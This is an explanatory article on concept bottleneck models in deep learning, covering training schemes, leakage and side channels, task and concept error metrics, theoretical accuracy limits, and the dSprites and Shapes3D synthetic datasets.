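# Interpretability and Accuracy in Concept-Based Deep Learning: What Task Error and Concept Error Show

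## Concept layers and the two errors they are judged by

A concept-based model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties that people have names for, then predicts the label from those properties alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might estimate that the beak is curved, the wings are black and the belly is not yellow, then predict the species from those estimates. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species from the pixels using thousands of internal numbers that have no agreed meaning.

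*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their present name and standard form. It tested them on bird species and on knee X-rays, where the label is the severity of arthritis and the concepts are signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The literature has grown quickly since, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, over 80% of them on images only. These models are attractive because a person can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct the ones that are wrong. However, a short list of named concepts may leave out something the label depends on, which would make the model less accurate. Researchers judge this tradeoff by task error, which is how often or by how much the predicted label is wrong, and concept error, which is the same measure for the concepts.

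### The model and three ways to train it

The bird example comes from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes from it, covering wing colour, beak shape and so on. Write $x$ for the image, $c$ for its list of $k$ concepts and $y$ for the species. One function, $g$, maps the image to predicted concepts $\hat{c}$, and another, $f$, maps those to a predicted label:

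$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The concept layer, or bottleneck, consists of the $k$ numbers that $g$ outputs. These are the only information $f$ receives about the image. In the bird model, $g$ is a large pretrained image network and $f$ is a single linear layer, so the weights of $f$ show how much "curved beak" counts towards each species. The knee model has 10 concepts and uses a small three-layer network for $f$, which is harder to interpret. Both models need concept annotations for training but only the image at test time.

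Let $L_Y$ measure the discrepancy between predicted and true label, and $L_{C_j}$ the discrepancy on the $j$-th concept. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. *Independent* training fits the two halves separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big).$$

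At test time $f$ nevertheless receives predicted concepts, which have a different distribution from anything it met in training. *Sequential* training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to its outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big).$$

Now $f$ can adapt to regular mistakes. If $\hat{g}$ often confuses black wings with dark brown ones, $f$ can put less weight on that distinction. *Joint* training fits both halves at once:

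$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

In this scheme, the label also shapes the concepts. A unit can move away from its annotation if doing so improves $f$'s label predictions enough, and a larger concept weight $\lambda$ raises the improvement required. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains its own variant this way and calls the weighted sum linear scalarization, a term from optimisation theory.

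As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the concept term disappears, so nothing trains the units to match their named concepts, and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a layer of width $k$. As $\lambda$ grows very large, no improvement in label prediction can offset a worse concept prediction, so $g$ ends up the same as under sequential training, and $f$ learns to predict the label from $g$'s outputs.

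A value of $\lambda$ does not carry over from one dataset to another. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knee dataset and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the bird dataset. Because the concept term is a sum over concepts, the average concept loss has a weight of about 1.1 for birds (0.01 × 112 concepts) and 10 for knees (1 × 10 concepts). On the knee dataset, $\lambda = 0.01$ was too low and produced a concept layer that matched the annotations less well.

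The importance of the exact weight seems to vary. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested a range of concept-loss weights in a relative of the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Task performance dropped when the weight was too high and concept performance dropped when it was too low, but both held up between 1 and 2.5. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which studies training across several data holders, found almost no change in task or concept accuracy on two medical benchmarks, ASIA and ALARM. However, it tried only weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so its results don't show what happens at much lower or higher weights.

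### Hard concepts, soft concepts and logits

For a yes-or-no concept, $g$ produces a real number $\ell$, called a logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts the logit into a probability, and a cut-off at 0.5 converts the probability into 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The designer can pass any of these three values to $f$. The concept is called hard if $f$ receives the 0 or 1, and soft if it receives the probability or the logit.

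Whether $f$ receives concepts as hard values, probabilities or logits can affect its predictions. Suppose two photographs have logits of 3 and 6 for "curved beak". As hard concepts, both are 1. As probabilities, they are 0.95 and 0.998, which are nearly the same. But the second logit is twice the first, so with a linear $f$ it contributes twice as much to the scores of curved-beaked species. Joint training can use this extra variation in the logits to encode information about the bird unrelated to its beak.

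Most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use continuous concept values, partly because these are easier to optimise. When Koh and colleagues fed probabilities instead of logits to the label predictor of their joint bird model, its task error rose from 0.199 to 0.224, and they suspected that squashing the logits made optimisation harder. Hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1, can carry less extra information, but they can still carry some. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that the standard concept labels give every species a unique pattern of 0s and 1s, so even a hard concept vector can identify the species.

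### What the concepts leave out, and what gets past them

A concept set is *complete* when it contains everything in the image that helps to predict the label. If two species have the same values for all 112 attributes and differ only in an unlisted ring around the eye, the set is incomplete, and no choice of $f$ can use the true concepts to tell them apart. Completeness depends on the task as well as the list, so the same attributes might be enough to tell gulls from crows.

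If the list of concepts is incomplete, training may encode useful missing information in the values of the listed concepts. *Leakage* is information in a learned concept value that goes beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face classifier whose "young" unit also encodes the name of a basketball team, because that helps to predict "male". Leakage is hard to notice because it need not lower accuracy.

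*Disentanglement* means that each part of a representation responds to only one factor of variation. A wing-colour unit is entangled if its output changes when only the beak changes. Debole and colleagues treat disentanglement as a separate requirement from accuracy, because a unit can match its annotations well on familiar data and still behave unpredictably when two properties that used to occur together no longer do.

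A *side channel* is a path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. It can restore accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but Koh and colleagues note that it prevents anyone from cleanly changing a single concept, because the side channel may carry the same concept implicitly.

In an *intervention*, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, and $f$ recomputes the label. For example, a birder who sees that the beak is curved changes the model's predicted value for that concept from 0.2 to 1 and checks whether the predicted species changes. An intervention changes a number inside the model, and it can improve the label prediction even when the concept does not cause the label in the world.

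### Measuring the two errors

For classification, task error is the share of the $n$ held-out inputs that get the wrong label. Concept error is the same share taken over all pairs of an input and a concept:

$$E_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{(i)} \neq y^{(i)}\big], \qquad E_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{c}_j^{(i)} \neq c_j^{(i)}\big],$$

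where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus the error.

When the target is a quantity, such as arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, the usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Koh and colleagues calculated it for the label and for each knee concept, then averaged over the concepts. They had first rescaled every concept to a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the mean would have a concept RMSE of about 1. Their bottleneck models had a concept RMSE of around 0.53.

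Concept error also depends on whose annotations are treated as correct. The knee X-rays have *instance-level* labels, which radiologists assigned to each image. The bird labels in common use are *class-level*. A single crowdworker annotated each photograph, but the results were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. This removes noise, but it also assigns a leg colour in photographs where the legs aren't visible. Saralajew and colleagues observe that a model that recognises the species can also look up the matching concept list and reach zero concept error without examining the beak.

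### Rare concepts and the model that always answers "absent"

In the CUB bird dataset, the average concept is labelled absent about nine times as often as present, and concept error gives equal weight to a correct "absent" and a correct "present". The invented figures below show a possible result for two models tested on 1,000 photographs and four rare concepts. One model always predicts "absent", while the other detects 80% of the cases where a concept is present but also raises some false alarms.

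| Concept | Photos that have it | Error, always "absent" | F1, always "absent" | Found / false alarms, detector | Error, detector | F1, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 40 / 50 | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Red wing patch | 30 | 3.0% | 0 | 24 / 30 | 3.6% | 0.57 |
| Crest | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 64 / 70 | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| Forked tail | 40 | 4.0% | 0 | 32 / 40 | 4.8% | 0.57 |
| **Average** | 50 | **5.0%** | **0** | 40 / 47.5 | **5.75%** | **0.58** |

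By concept error the useless model wins. The F1 score reverses the verdict, because correct absences do not enter into it. With $TP$ for cases found, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for cases missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A model that finds nothing scores 0, however rare the concept.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a similar case with real data, a model that reads signs of pain in the faces of sheep. Its pooled concept accuracy was 0.801, below the 0.869 of a constant predictor that always gives the most common answer. But when every facial state counted equally, the model's recall (the share of true cases it finds) was 0.563, against 0.429 for the constant predictor. The normal state dominates most clinical data, but models are needed to detect the abnormal ones.

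The other common check is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting half. Giving every photograph the same score results in an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking results in 1. Debole and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because it is robust to rare concepts and, since it needs no cut-off, works for comparing models whose concept scores are on different scales.

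That robustness has limits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) studied a related problem, testing measures of how well a verbal description fits the behaviour of a single unit in a network. On rare concepts, accuracy and AUC could not distinguish a perfect match from an overly generic one, while F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve could. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak, and a unit responds equally to 40 birds of prey, including those 10. Its error is 3% and its AUC is about 0.98, yet three quarters of its positive answers are wrong and its F1 is 0.40. It is worth reporting both AUC and F1 because AUC can identify a model that has learned nothing about a concept, but F1 can also identify one that has learned something too broad.

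Accuracy can also be misleading for models that activate only a few concepts per image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, note that a method can score high accuracy by leaving most concepts inactive. They instead measure precision, the share of active concepts that are present.

Researchers also deal with rare concepts by removing them. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of 18 knee concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. They kept only the bird attributes that the vote marked as present in 10 or more species, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. They also weighted the bird concept loss to favour the rarer label. Published concept errors on these two datasets therefore cover the more common of the original concepts.

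### Plotting task error against concept error

Since each model has two errors, a scatter plot is a natural way to compare many models, with concept error on one axis and task error on the other. Each point is one trained model, and the best position is the corner where both errors are closest to zero. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both errors and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of models that no other model dominates.

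In an invented example, bird model P has a task error of 20% and a concept error of 3%, Q has 18% and 6%, and R has 21% and 5%. P dominates R because both of its errors are lower, so neither measure gives a reason to choose R. Choosing Q over P lowers task error by two points but raises concept error by three, so the frontier from P to Q shows a trade-off. If a single model had the lowest value on both axes, the frontier would shrink to one point and there would be no trade-off among the models on the plot. Koh and colleagues drew such a plot for each of their datasets and found little trade-off on the knee dataset and some on the bird dataset.

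On a plot of task error against concept error, the black-box baseline's position on the concept axis is a convention, because the baseline makes no concept predictions. Koh and colleagues gave it the error of a mean predictor on the knee dataset and of a random predictor on the bird dataset. The frontier covers only models that somebody trained, so a better architecture or a longer search can move it. Researchers usually trace it by sweeping $\lambda$, but a weighted sum can miss points where the frontier bends inwards. Also, $\lambda$ weights training losses, while the axes show held-out errors. The plotted concept error is an average, with all the weaknesses of the table above.

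### Where the belief in a trade-off came from

Predicting attributes first predates modern deep learning. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "mustache", "round face" and "eyeglasses". A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs from uncontrolled settings, the attributes alone reached 83.62% accuracy. Adding "similes", which score how much part of a face resembles the same part of a reference person's face, raised this to 85.29%. Both accuracies were higher than that of any earlier method.

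Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling's *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009) used an attribute layer to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. A model that can detect stripes and hooves, for example, may be able to find a zebra from a description alone. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) contains the data for this work, with 30,475 images of 50 animal classes and 85 attribute values for each class.

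Networks that learned directly from pixels later surpassed the attribute-based systems. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% on the same face benchmark with a nine-layer network and no named attributes. Koh and colleagues trace the perceived conflict between accuracy and concepts to this episode, but it is weak evidence about concept layers. DeepFace learned from four million labelled photographs, whereas each of the 2009 attribute classifiers was a support vector machine (a much simpler kind of model) trained on hand-designed image features from about a thousand labelled examples. The gap of nearly 14 points reflects all of these differences, and only a comparison that holds the network and the data fixed could isolate how much accuracy is lost by adding a concept layer.

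Panousis and Marcos recount that as attribute research moved to methods that optimised classification as a whole, improvements on the final task often directly worsened the prediction of individual attributes. Knab and colleagues still count this tension among the field's central challenges. They attribute it to incomplete concepts, arguing that when the concepts omit something the label depends on, the model must perform worse than an unconstrained network, and that a longer concept list or a more complex $f$ can recover the lost performance only by making the model harder to understand.

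## Theory: when a concept layer must cost accuracy and when it can help

A short calculation shows when an incomplete concept set reduces accuracy, and by how much. Even with a complete set, a model can lose accuracy if its label predictor is too simple. But a concept layer may also help, because a model with less to learn from noisy labels may need less data.

### Completeness and the accuracy ceiling

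Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a concept set complete when

$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0.$$

Here $X$ is the image, $C$ its true concepts and $Y$ its label, all treated as random variables. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, $H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid X,C)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, once the concepts are known.

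Suppose the label predictor $f$ receives the true concepts as 0s and 1s. Two images with the same concept list $c$ look identical to it, so it must give them the same label. Its best choice is the label that is most common among images with that list. Therefore

$$P(f(C)=Y)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(Y=f(c)\mid c)\;\le\;\sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(Y=y\mid c).$$

The right-hand side is a ceiling on accuracy. More data or a larger $f$ cannot raise it, but a better list of concepts can.

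If the set is exactly complete, the ceiling is at least as high as the accuracy of the best classifier that sees the image. If it is nearly complete, Pinsker's inequality limits the drop in accuracy to $\sqrt{I/2}$, with $I$ in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, an $I$ of 0.02 nats lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

But an incomplete concept set does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose 70% of the birds with a certain concept list are crows. The photograph raises the probability of a crow to 90% for a third of these birds and lowers it to 60% for the rest. The photograph adds information, but "crow" is still the best guess in both cases.

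Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. He also notes that models with automatically generated concept lists are still less accurate than black boxes, which he takes as a sign that the lists are incomplete. This evidence is weaker, because a simple $f$ or badly predicted concepts would produce the same gap. His own experiment gives more direct evidence. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for one with a side channel.

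The ceiling applies to true, hard concepts. Leakage through soft ones can carry a model past it.

The ceiling on accuracy may not apply in one common design. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a "linearity problem" in models that compute concept scores with one linear layer and predict the label from them with another. Two linear maps in a row amount to a single linear map. If the model has as many linearly independent concept scores as image features, the second layer can undo the first and recover every feature. A list of random words would then allow the same accuracy as a list of carefully chosen concepts. The paper's remedy is to put a nonlinear function between two linear layers in the concept encoder, so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy again.

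### Six concepts for 256 classes

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task with a deliberately incomplete concept set from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. They took the eight attributes closest to an even split, $a_1$ to $a_8$, and read them as an eight-digit binary number, which gives each photograph one of $2^8=256$ labels. The models received only $a_1$ to $a_6$ as concepts.

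Knowing those six values narrows the 256 labels to four, one for each combination of $a_7$ and $a_8$. If the two hidden attributes were balanced and independent of each other and of the other six, each combination would have a probability of 1/4, so the ceiling would be 25%. The missing information would then be 2 bits, assuming the photograph determines both attributes.

The ceiling cannot be lower than 25%, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is never below 1/4. Real attributes are unlikely to be perfectly balanced and independent, so the true ceiling for these photographs is probably somewhat higher. For example, if each hidden attribute had a 60–40 split and they were still independent, the ceiling would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

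Hard concepts also limit accuracy here, even if the units no longer match the concepts they are named for. Six units that are each 0 or 1 can form only $2^6=64$ patterns, so $f$ can output at most 64 of the 256 labels. If all labels are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed 64/256, again 25%. Representing each concept by a vector removes this limit, and on this task the concept embedding model beat the black-box baseline by about 5 points.

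Concept error gives no warning of the problem. A model could predict all six concepts perfectly and still get 75% of the labels wrong.

In the bird dataset, by contrast, each species has a unique concept list, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%. Incompleteness therefore can't explain the errors of bird models that use the full list.

### A label predictor that is too simple

Consider two yes-or-no concepts and the label $y=c_1\text{ XOR }c_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The concepts are complete, since they determine the label. A linear predictor computes $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ and answers 1 if the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would need

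$$b\le 0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, so $w_1+w_2+b>-b\ge 0$, which contradicts the last condition. A linear predictor must therefore get at least one of the four cases wrong, and if they are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%. Ordinary training with logistic regression does even worse, because the loss on this task is lowest when both weights are zero and every input gets a probability of 50%.

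A small hidden layer in $f$ solves the problem, and so does an extra concept for "exactly one of the two". *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) uses XOR to show that a side channel can solve it too. One side-channel unit can represent "$c_1$ but not $c_2$" and another "$c_2$ but not $c_1$", and a linear layer then only has to add them. This side channel contains nothing about the image that the concepts lack, so an accuracy gain from a side channel does not show that the concepts were incomplete.

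Debot and Marra found the same effect on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The concepts are the digits, which determine the sum, but models limited to linear prediction from concepts were accurate only when they relied on the side channel, and very inaccurate when they had to rely on the concepts. A model that applies logical rules to the concepts did no better at first, although rules can express the task. After Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules, it was nearly perfect and barely used the side channel. Some of the lost accuracy on this task therefore came from the learning method.

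Debot and Marra distinguish between a model whose label predictor $f$ people can read, such as a linear layer, and a model whose label predictor receives only concepts. Making $f$ easier to read can lead a model to use its side channel more, so the two kinds of interpretability can conflict.

Linearity is no obstacle for the birds. Let $c^{(s)}$ be the concept list of species $s$, and give that species the score

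$$2\,c\cdot c^{(s)}-\lVert c^{(s)}\rVert^2=\lVert c\rVert^2-\lVert c-c^{(s)}\rVert^2.$$

The left side is linear in $c$, and the right side is highest for the species whose list differs from $c$ in the fewest places. Since no two species have the same list, this linear rule always picks the right species when the concepts are correct. Any loss of accuracy in the standard bird model must therefore come from errors in predicting the concepts or in learning $f$.

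### What a restricted model gains when data are limited

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, study how requiring a model to be interpretable affects its accuracy, without defining interpretability. They take the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all models a learner could choose and assume that a given subset $\mathcal{H}_I$ is interpretable. The chosen model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error of any model in the set the learner chooses from. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing with a finite sample.

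Restricting the choice to $\mathcal{H}_I$ can never reduce the approximation error. Incomplete concepts and an overly simple $f$ both increase it. But a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck, so the estimation error may fall. For a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors, the estimation error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

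$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the set can label in every possible way. A subset never has a larger $V$ than the full set.

With plenty of data, both sets have a small estimation error, so any increase in approximation error lowers accuracy. With less data, the fall in estimation error can cancel or outweigh the increase. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) also treats interpretability as a constraint, and holds that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

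However, the larger set can have the lower estimation error if it contains a nearly perfect model and the smaller set does not, because its error may then shrink in proportion to $V/m$ instead of $\sqrt{V/m}$. Suppose $V$ is 1,000 for the full set and 100 for the restricted one, and ignore constants. At 10,000 examples, $V/m$ for the full set and $\sqrt{V/m}$ for the restricted set both equal 0.1. At 100,000, they are 0.01 and about 0.03, even though the restricted set is ten times simpler by this measure.

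Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues contrast theoretical results in which concept supervision improves generalisation bounds with experiments in which it reduces accuracy. These findings are compatible because such bounds limit the difference between training error and test error, and a concept layer can make that difference smaller while increasing both errors.

Interpretability may also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. A bird might belong to a species if it has a curved beak and black wings, or a crest and a red belly, or a forked tail. No efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt. Learning becomes efficient if the algorithm can express the rule as a long list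 of three-way alternatives, all of which must hold. But with 20 concepts there are $(2\times 20)^3=64{,}000$ possible alternatives, and the result could be very hard to read.

The framework applies only loosely to concept models. It assumes that the set of interpretable models does not depend on the training sample, but a concept model learns to predict concepts and labels from the same images. Dziugaite and colleagues leave sample-dependent sets as an open problem. The framework also treats interpretability only as a restriction on which models can be chosen, so it leaves out the additional information that concept annotations give the learner.

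### A linear model in which concepts help

Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case that does include the extra information. The input $X$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed components of equal variance. The $k$ concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts:

$$C=XB+\varepsilon_C,\qquad Y=Cb+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The noise is normal, with variance $\sigma_C^2$ for each concept and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the label. The assumptions that $B^\top B=I_k$ and that $b$ has length 1 simplify the algebra.

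The standard model is a single least-squares regression from $X$ to $Y$, fitted to $n$ examples. The independent bottleneck consists of one regression from $X$ to $C$ and another from $C$ to $Y$, each fitted to its own dataset of $n$ examples. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from $X$. As $n$ goes to infinity,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_C^2+(k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}.$$

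The bound follows from the rule of thumb that a regression's excess error is about the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by $n$. The standard model estimates $d$ coefficients from labels that contain both kinds of noise, which gives $d(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)/n$. In the bottleneck, predicting the concepts contributes $d\sigma_C^2/n$. Predicting the label from them contributes at most $k\sigma_Y^2/n$, because that step has only $k$ coefficients. The bottleneck has the advantage because it estimates fewer coefficients from noisy labels.

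The choice of numbers matters a great deal:

| Case | Inputs $d$ | Concepts $k$ | Label noise $\sigma_Y^2$ | Concept noise $\sigma_C^2$ | Bound on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, clean concepts and noisy labels | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10 |
| Many, noisy concepts and clean labels | 200 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 / 1.1 ≈ 0.95 |

In the first case the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. In the second, the guaranteed reduction is only about 5%.

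Even a tenfold reduction in excess error can be a small change in total error. In the first case, with an input variance of 1, the formulas in the proof give total errors of about 1.112 for the bottleneck and 1.222 for the standard model at 10,000 examples. At a million examples, the errors are 1.1001 and 1.1011. Both approach the noise floor of 1.1, the lowest error possible when predicting from $X$.

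The bound never exceeds 1, since $k$ cannot be larger than $d$ under these assumptions. But the assumptions also rule out both ways a concept layer can reduce accuracy, because the concepts are complete (the input affects the label only through them) and a linear $f$ is the right kind of predictor. The bottleneck also gets $n$ inputs with concept annotations that the standard model does not have. The result therefore shows how a concept layer can help, but not that real concept layers never reduce accuracy. It is consistent with the knee X-ray results, where there were only 10 concepts and a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the black-box baseline.

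### Bayesian generalisation error

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, study a linear network that is trained jointly. It computes $c=Bx$ and $y=ABx$, with $N$ inputs, $K$ concepts and $M$ outputs. They assume Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over all plausible parameter values instead of choosing one set. The expected error, measured as the divergence between the true and predicted distributions, is then approximately $\Lambda/n$ for a large sample of size $n$. Their main theorem is that

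$$\Lambda=\tfrac12(M+N)K.$$

This is half the number of parameters, as in an ordinary statistical model. In a network without concept labels, however, many parameter values give the same predictions. For instance, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $AB$ unchanged. This redundancy lowers $\Lambda$. Concept labels remove the redundancy by fixing $B$, which also fixes $A$.

With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and one output, the bottleneck has $\Lambda=505$, while the formula that Hayashi and Sawada quote for a label-only network of the same shape gives 50. These values are not directly comparable, because the bottleneck's error covers the label and all ten concepts, while the other network's error covers only the label. The theorem therefore does not show whether the concept layer increases task error.

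A fairer comparison is with a multitask network, which outputs the label and concepts side by side. If the ten concepts are linearly independent, a multitask network with 10 hidden units also has $\Lambda=505$, and one with 20 hidden units has 510. The result changes if the concepts are redundant. Suppose the label and all ten concepts depend on just five underlying directions in the input. A multitask network with five hidden units then has $\Lambda=265$, because it can learn those directions once and share them. The bottleneck still has to learn all 1,000 entries of $B$, so its $\Lambda$ is at least 500. (The theorem's exact value requires linearly independent concepts, since otherwise fixing $B$ does not fix $A$.)

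*Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) extends the analysis to models with annotations for only some of their concepts, and proves that they generalise better than fully annotated models. This is less surprising if the error again includes the concepts, because a model with fewer annotated concepts has less to predict. Both papers cover linear networks and large samples, although the 2023 results could also apply to the last layers of a deep network whose earlier layers stay fixed.

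### Inferring one error from the other

In Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, the average concept error was 3.4%. If errors on the 112 concepts were independent and equally likely, the probability of getting every concept right on a given image would be

$$(1-0.034)^{112}\approx 0.021.$$

Only about 2% of images would have no concept errors, and the average image would have 3.8. Yet the model identified the species correctly about 76% of the time.

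Redundancy among the concepts explains part of this difference. The linear rule above picks the species with the closest concept list, so it can be right even when several concepts are wrong. To confuse two species that differ in 11 concepts, the model would have to get at least 6 of those 11 wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is about 6 in 10 million. Even for two species that differ in only three concepts, it is about 0.3%.

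But this explanation proves too much. If errors were independent and most species differed in more than a few concepts, a good label predictor would be right nearly every time, and 76% would be surprisingly low. The errors are probably correlated, so that many occur together on the same image. In an extreme case, the model might predict a perfect list for 76% of images and the complete list of a wrong species for the other 24%. The average concept error would be 3.4% if the wrong list differed from the right one in about 16 places:

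$$0.24\times\frac{16}{112}\approx 0.034.$$

That number is plausible, because two unrelated species would differ in about 20 of the 112 concepts if every concept were present in a tenth of species. Class-level labels make this pattern likely, since a model that mistakes one species for another is likely to get all the concepts that distinguish them wrong at once. A count of wrong concepts per image could show how often this happens, which the two averages cannot.

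Soft concepts may also help. A concept with a predicted probability of 0.45 counts as absent when researchers calculate concept error, but $f$ can still use the 0.45 as weak evidence that the concept is present. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 substantially reduced an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy on the birds but barely changed how well it learned the concepts. The model could have lost accuracy because rounding removed legitimate uncertainty about the concepts or because it removed leakage, since rounding removes both.

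How much a wrong concept hurts accuracy depends on the task. Every case in the table below has a 3.4% concept error, independent errors and hard concepts, and $f$ makes the best possible use of the true concepts.

| Task | Task error with perfect concepts | Task error with 3.4% concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes that differ in all 11 concepts, decided by majority | 0% | 0.00006% |
| XOR of two concepts | 0% | 6.6% |
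| Whether the number of concepts present, out of 112, is odd | 0% | 50.0% |
| Eight-attribute label with six known concepts and two balanced, independent hidden attributes | 75% | 79.7% |

A low concept error is therefore compatible with almost any task error. The general guarantee is weak. If $f$ is always right when it receives the true hard concepts, then a wrong label requires at least one wrong concept, so

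$$E_{\text{task}}\le k\,E_{\text{concept}}.$$

With 112 concepts, guaranteeing a task error below 5% would require a concept error below 0.045%. At a concept error of 3.4%, the bound is above 100% and so places no limit on task error.

Low task error does not guarantee low concept error either. If a model always predicts "curved beak" when the beak is straight and "straight beak" when it is curved, a label predictor trained on its outputs can reverse the corresponding weight, leaving task error unaffected even though the concept is wrong every time. Training $f$ on the true concepts prevents this adjustment, but when concepts are redundant, mistakes on those the label does not need can still leave task error unchanged.

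## Experiments on synthetic images: concept supervision and disentanglement on dSprites and Shapes3D

The calculations above show which combinations of task error and concept error are possible, but not which ones trained networks produce. To find out, researchers often use synthetic images, because they know the true value of every concept in them. Much of this work uses the dSprites and Shapes3D datasets.

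### Two datasets with known factors

Each dSprites image shows one flat white shape on a black background. Five factors vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Shapes3D shows a solid object in a coloured room and has six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object (10 values each), size (8), shape (4) and viewing angle (15). Both datasets contain every combination of their factors exactly once, at 64 × 64 pixels, so the numbers of images are

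$$3\times6\times40\times32\times32=737{,}280\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times10\times10\times8\times4\times15=480{,}000.$$

A program drew each image from its factor values, so the concept labels contain no annotator mistakes, and any concept error comes from the model. Rotation in dSprites is a partial exception, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and its image therefore does not determine the rotation label. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) left rotation out of its dSprites puzzles for this reason.

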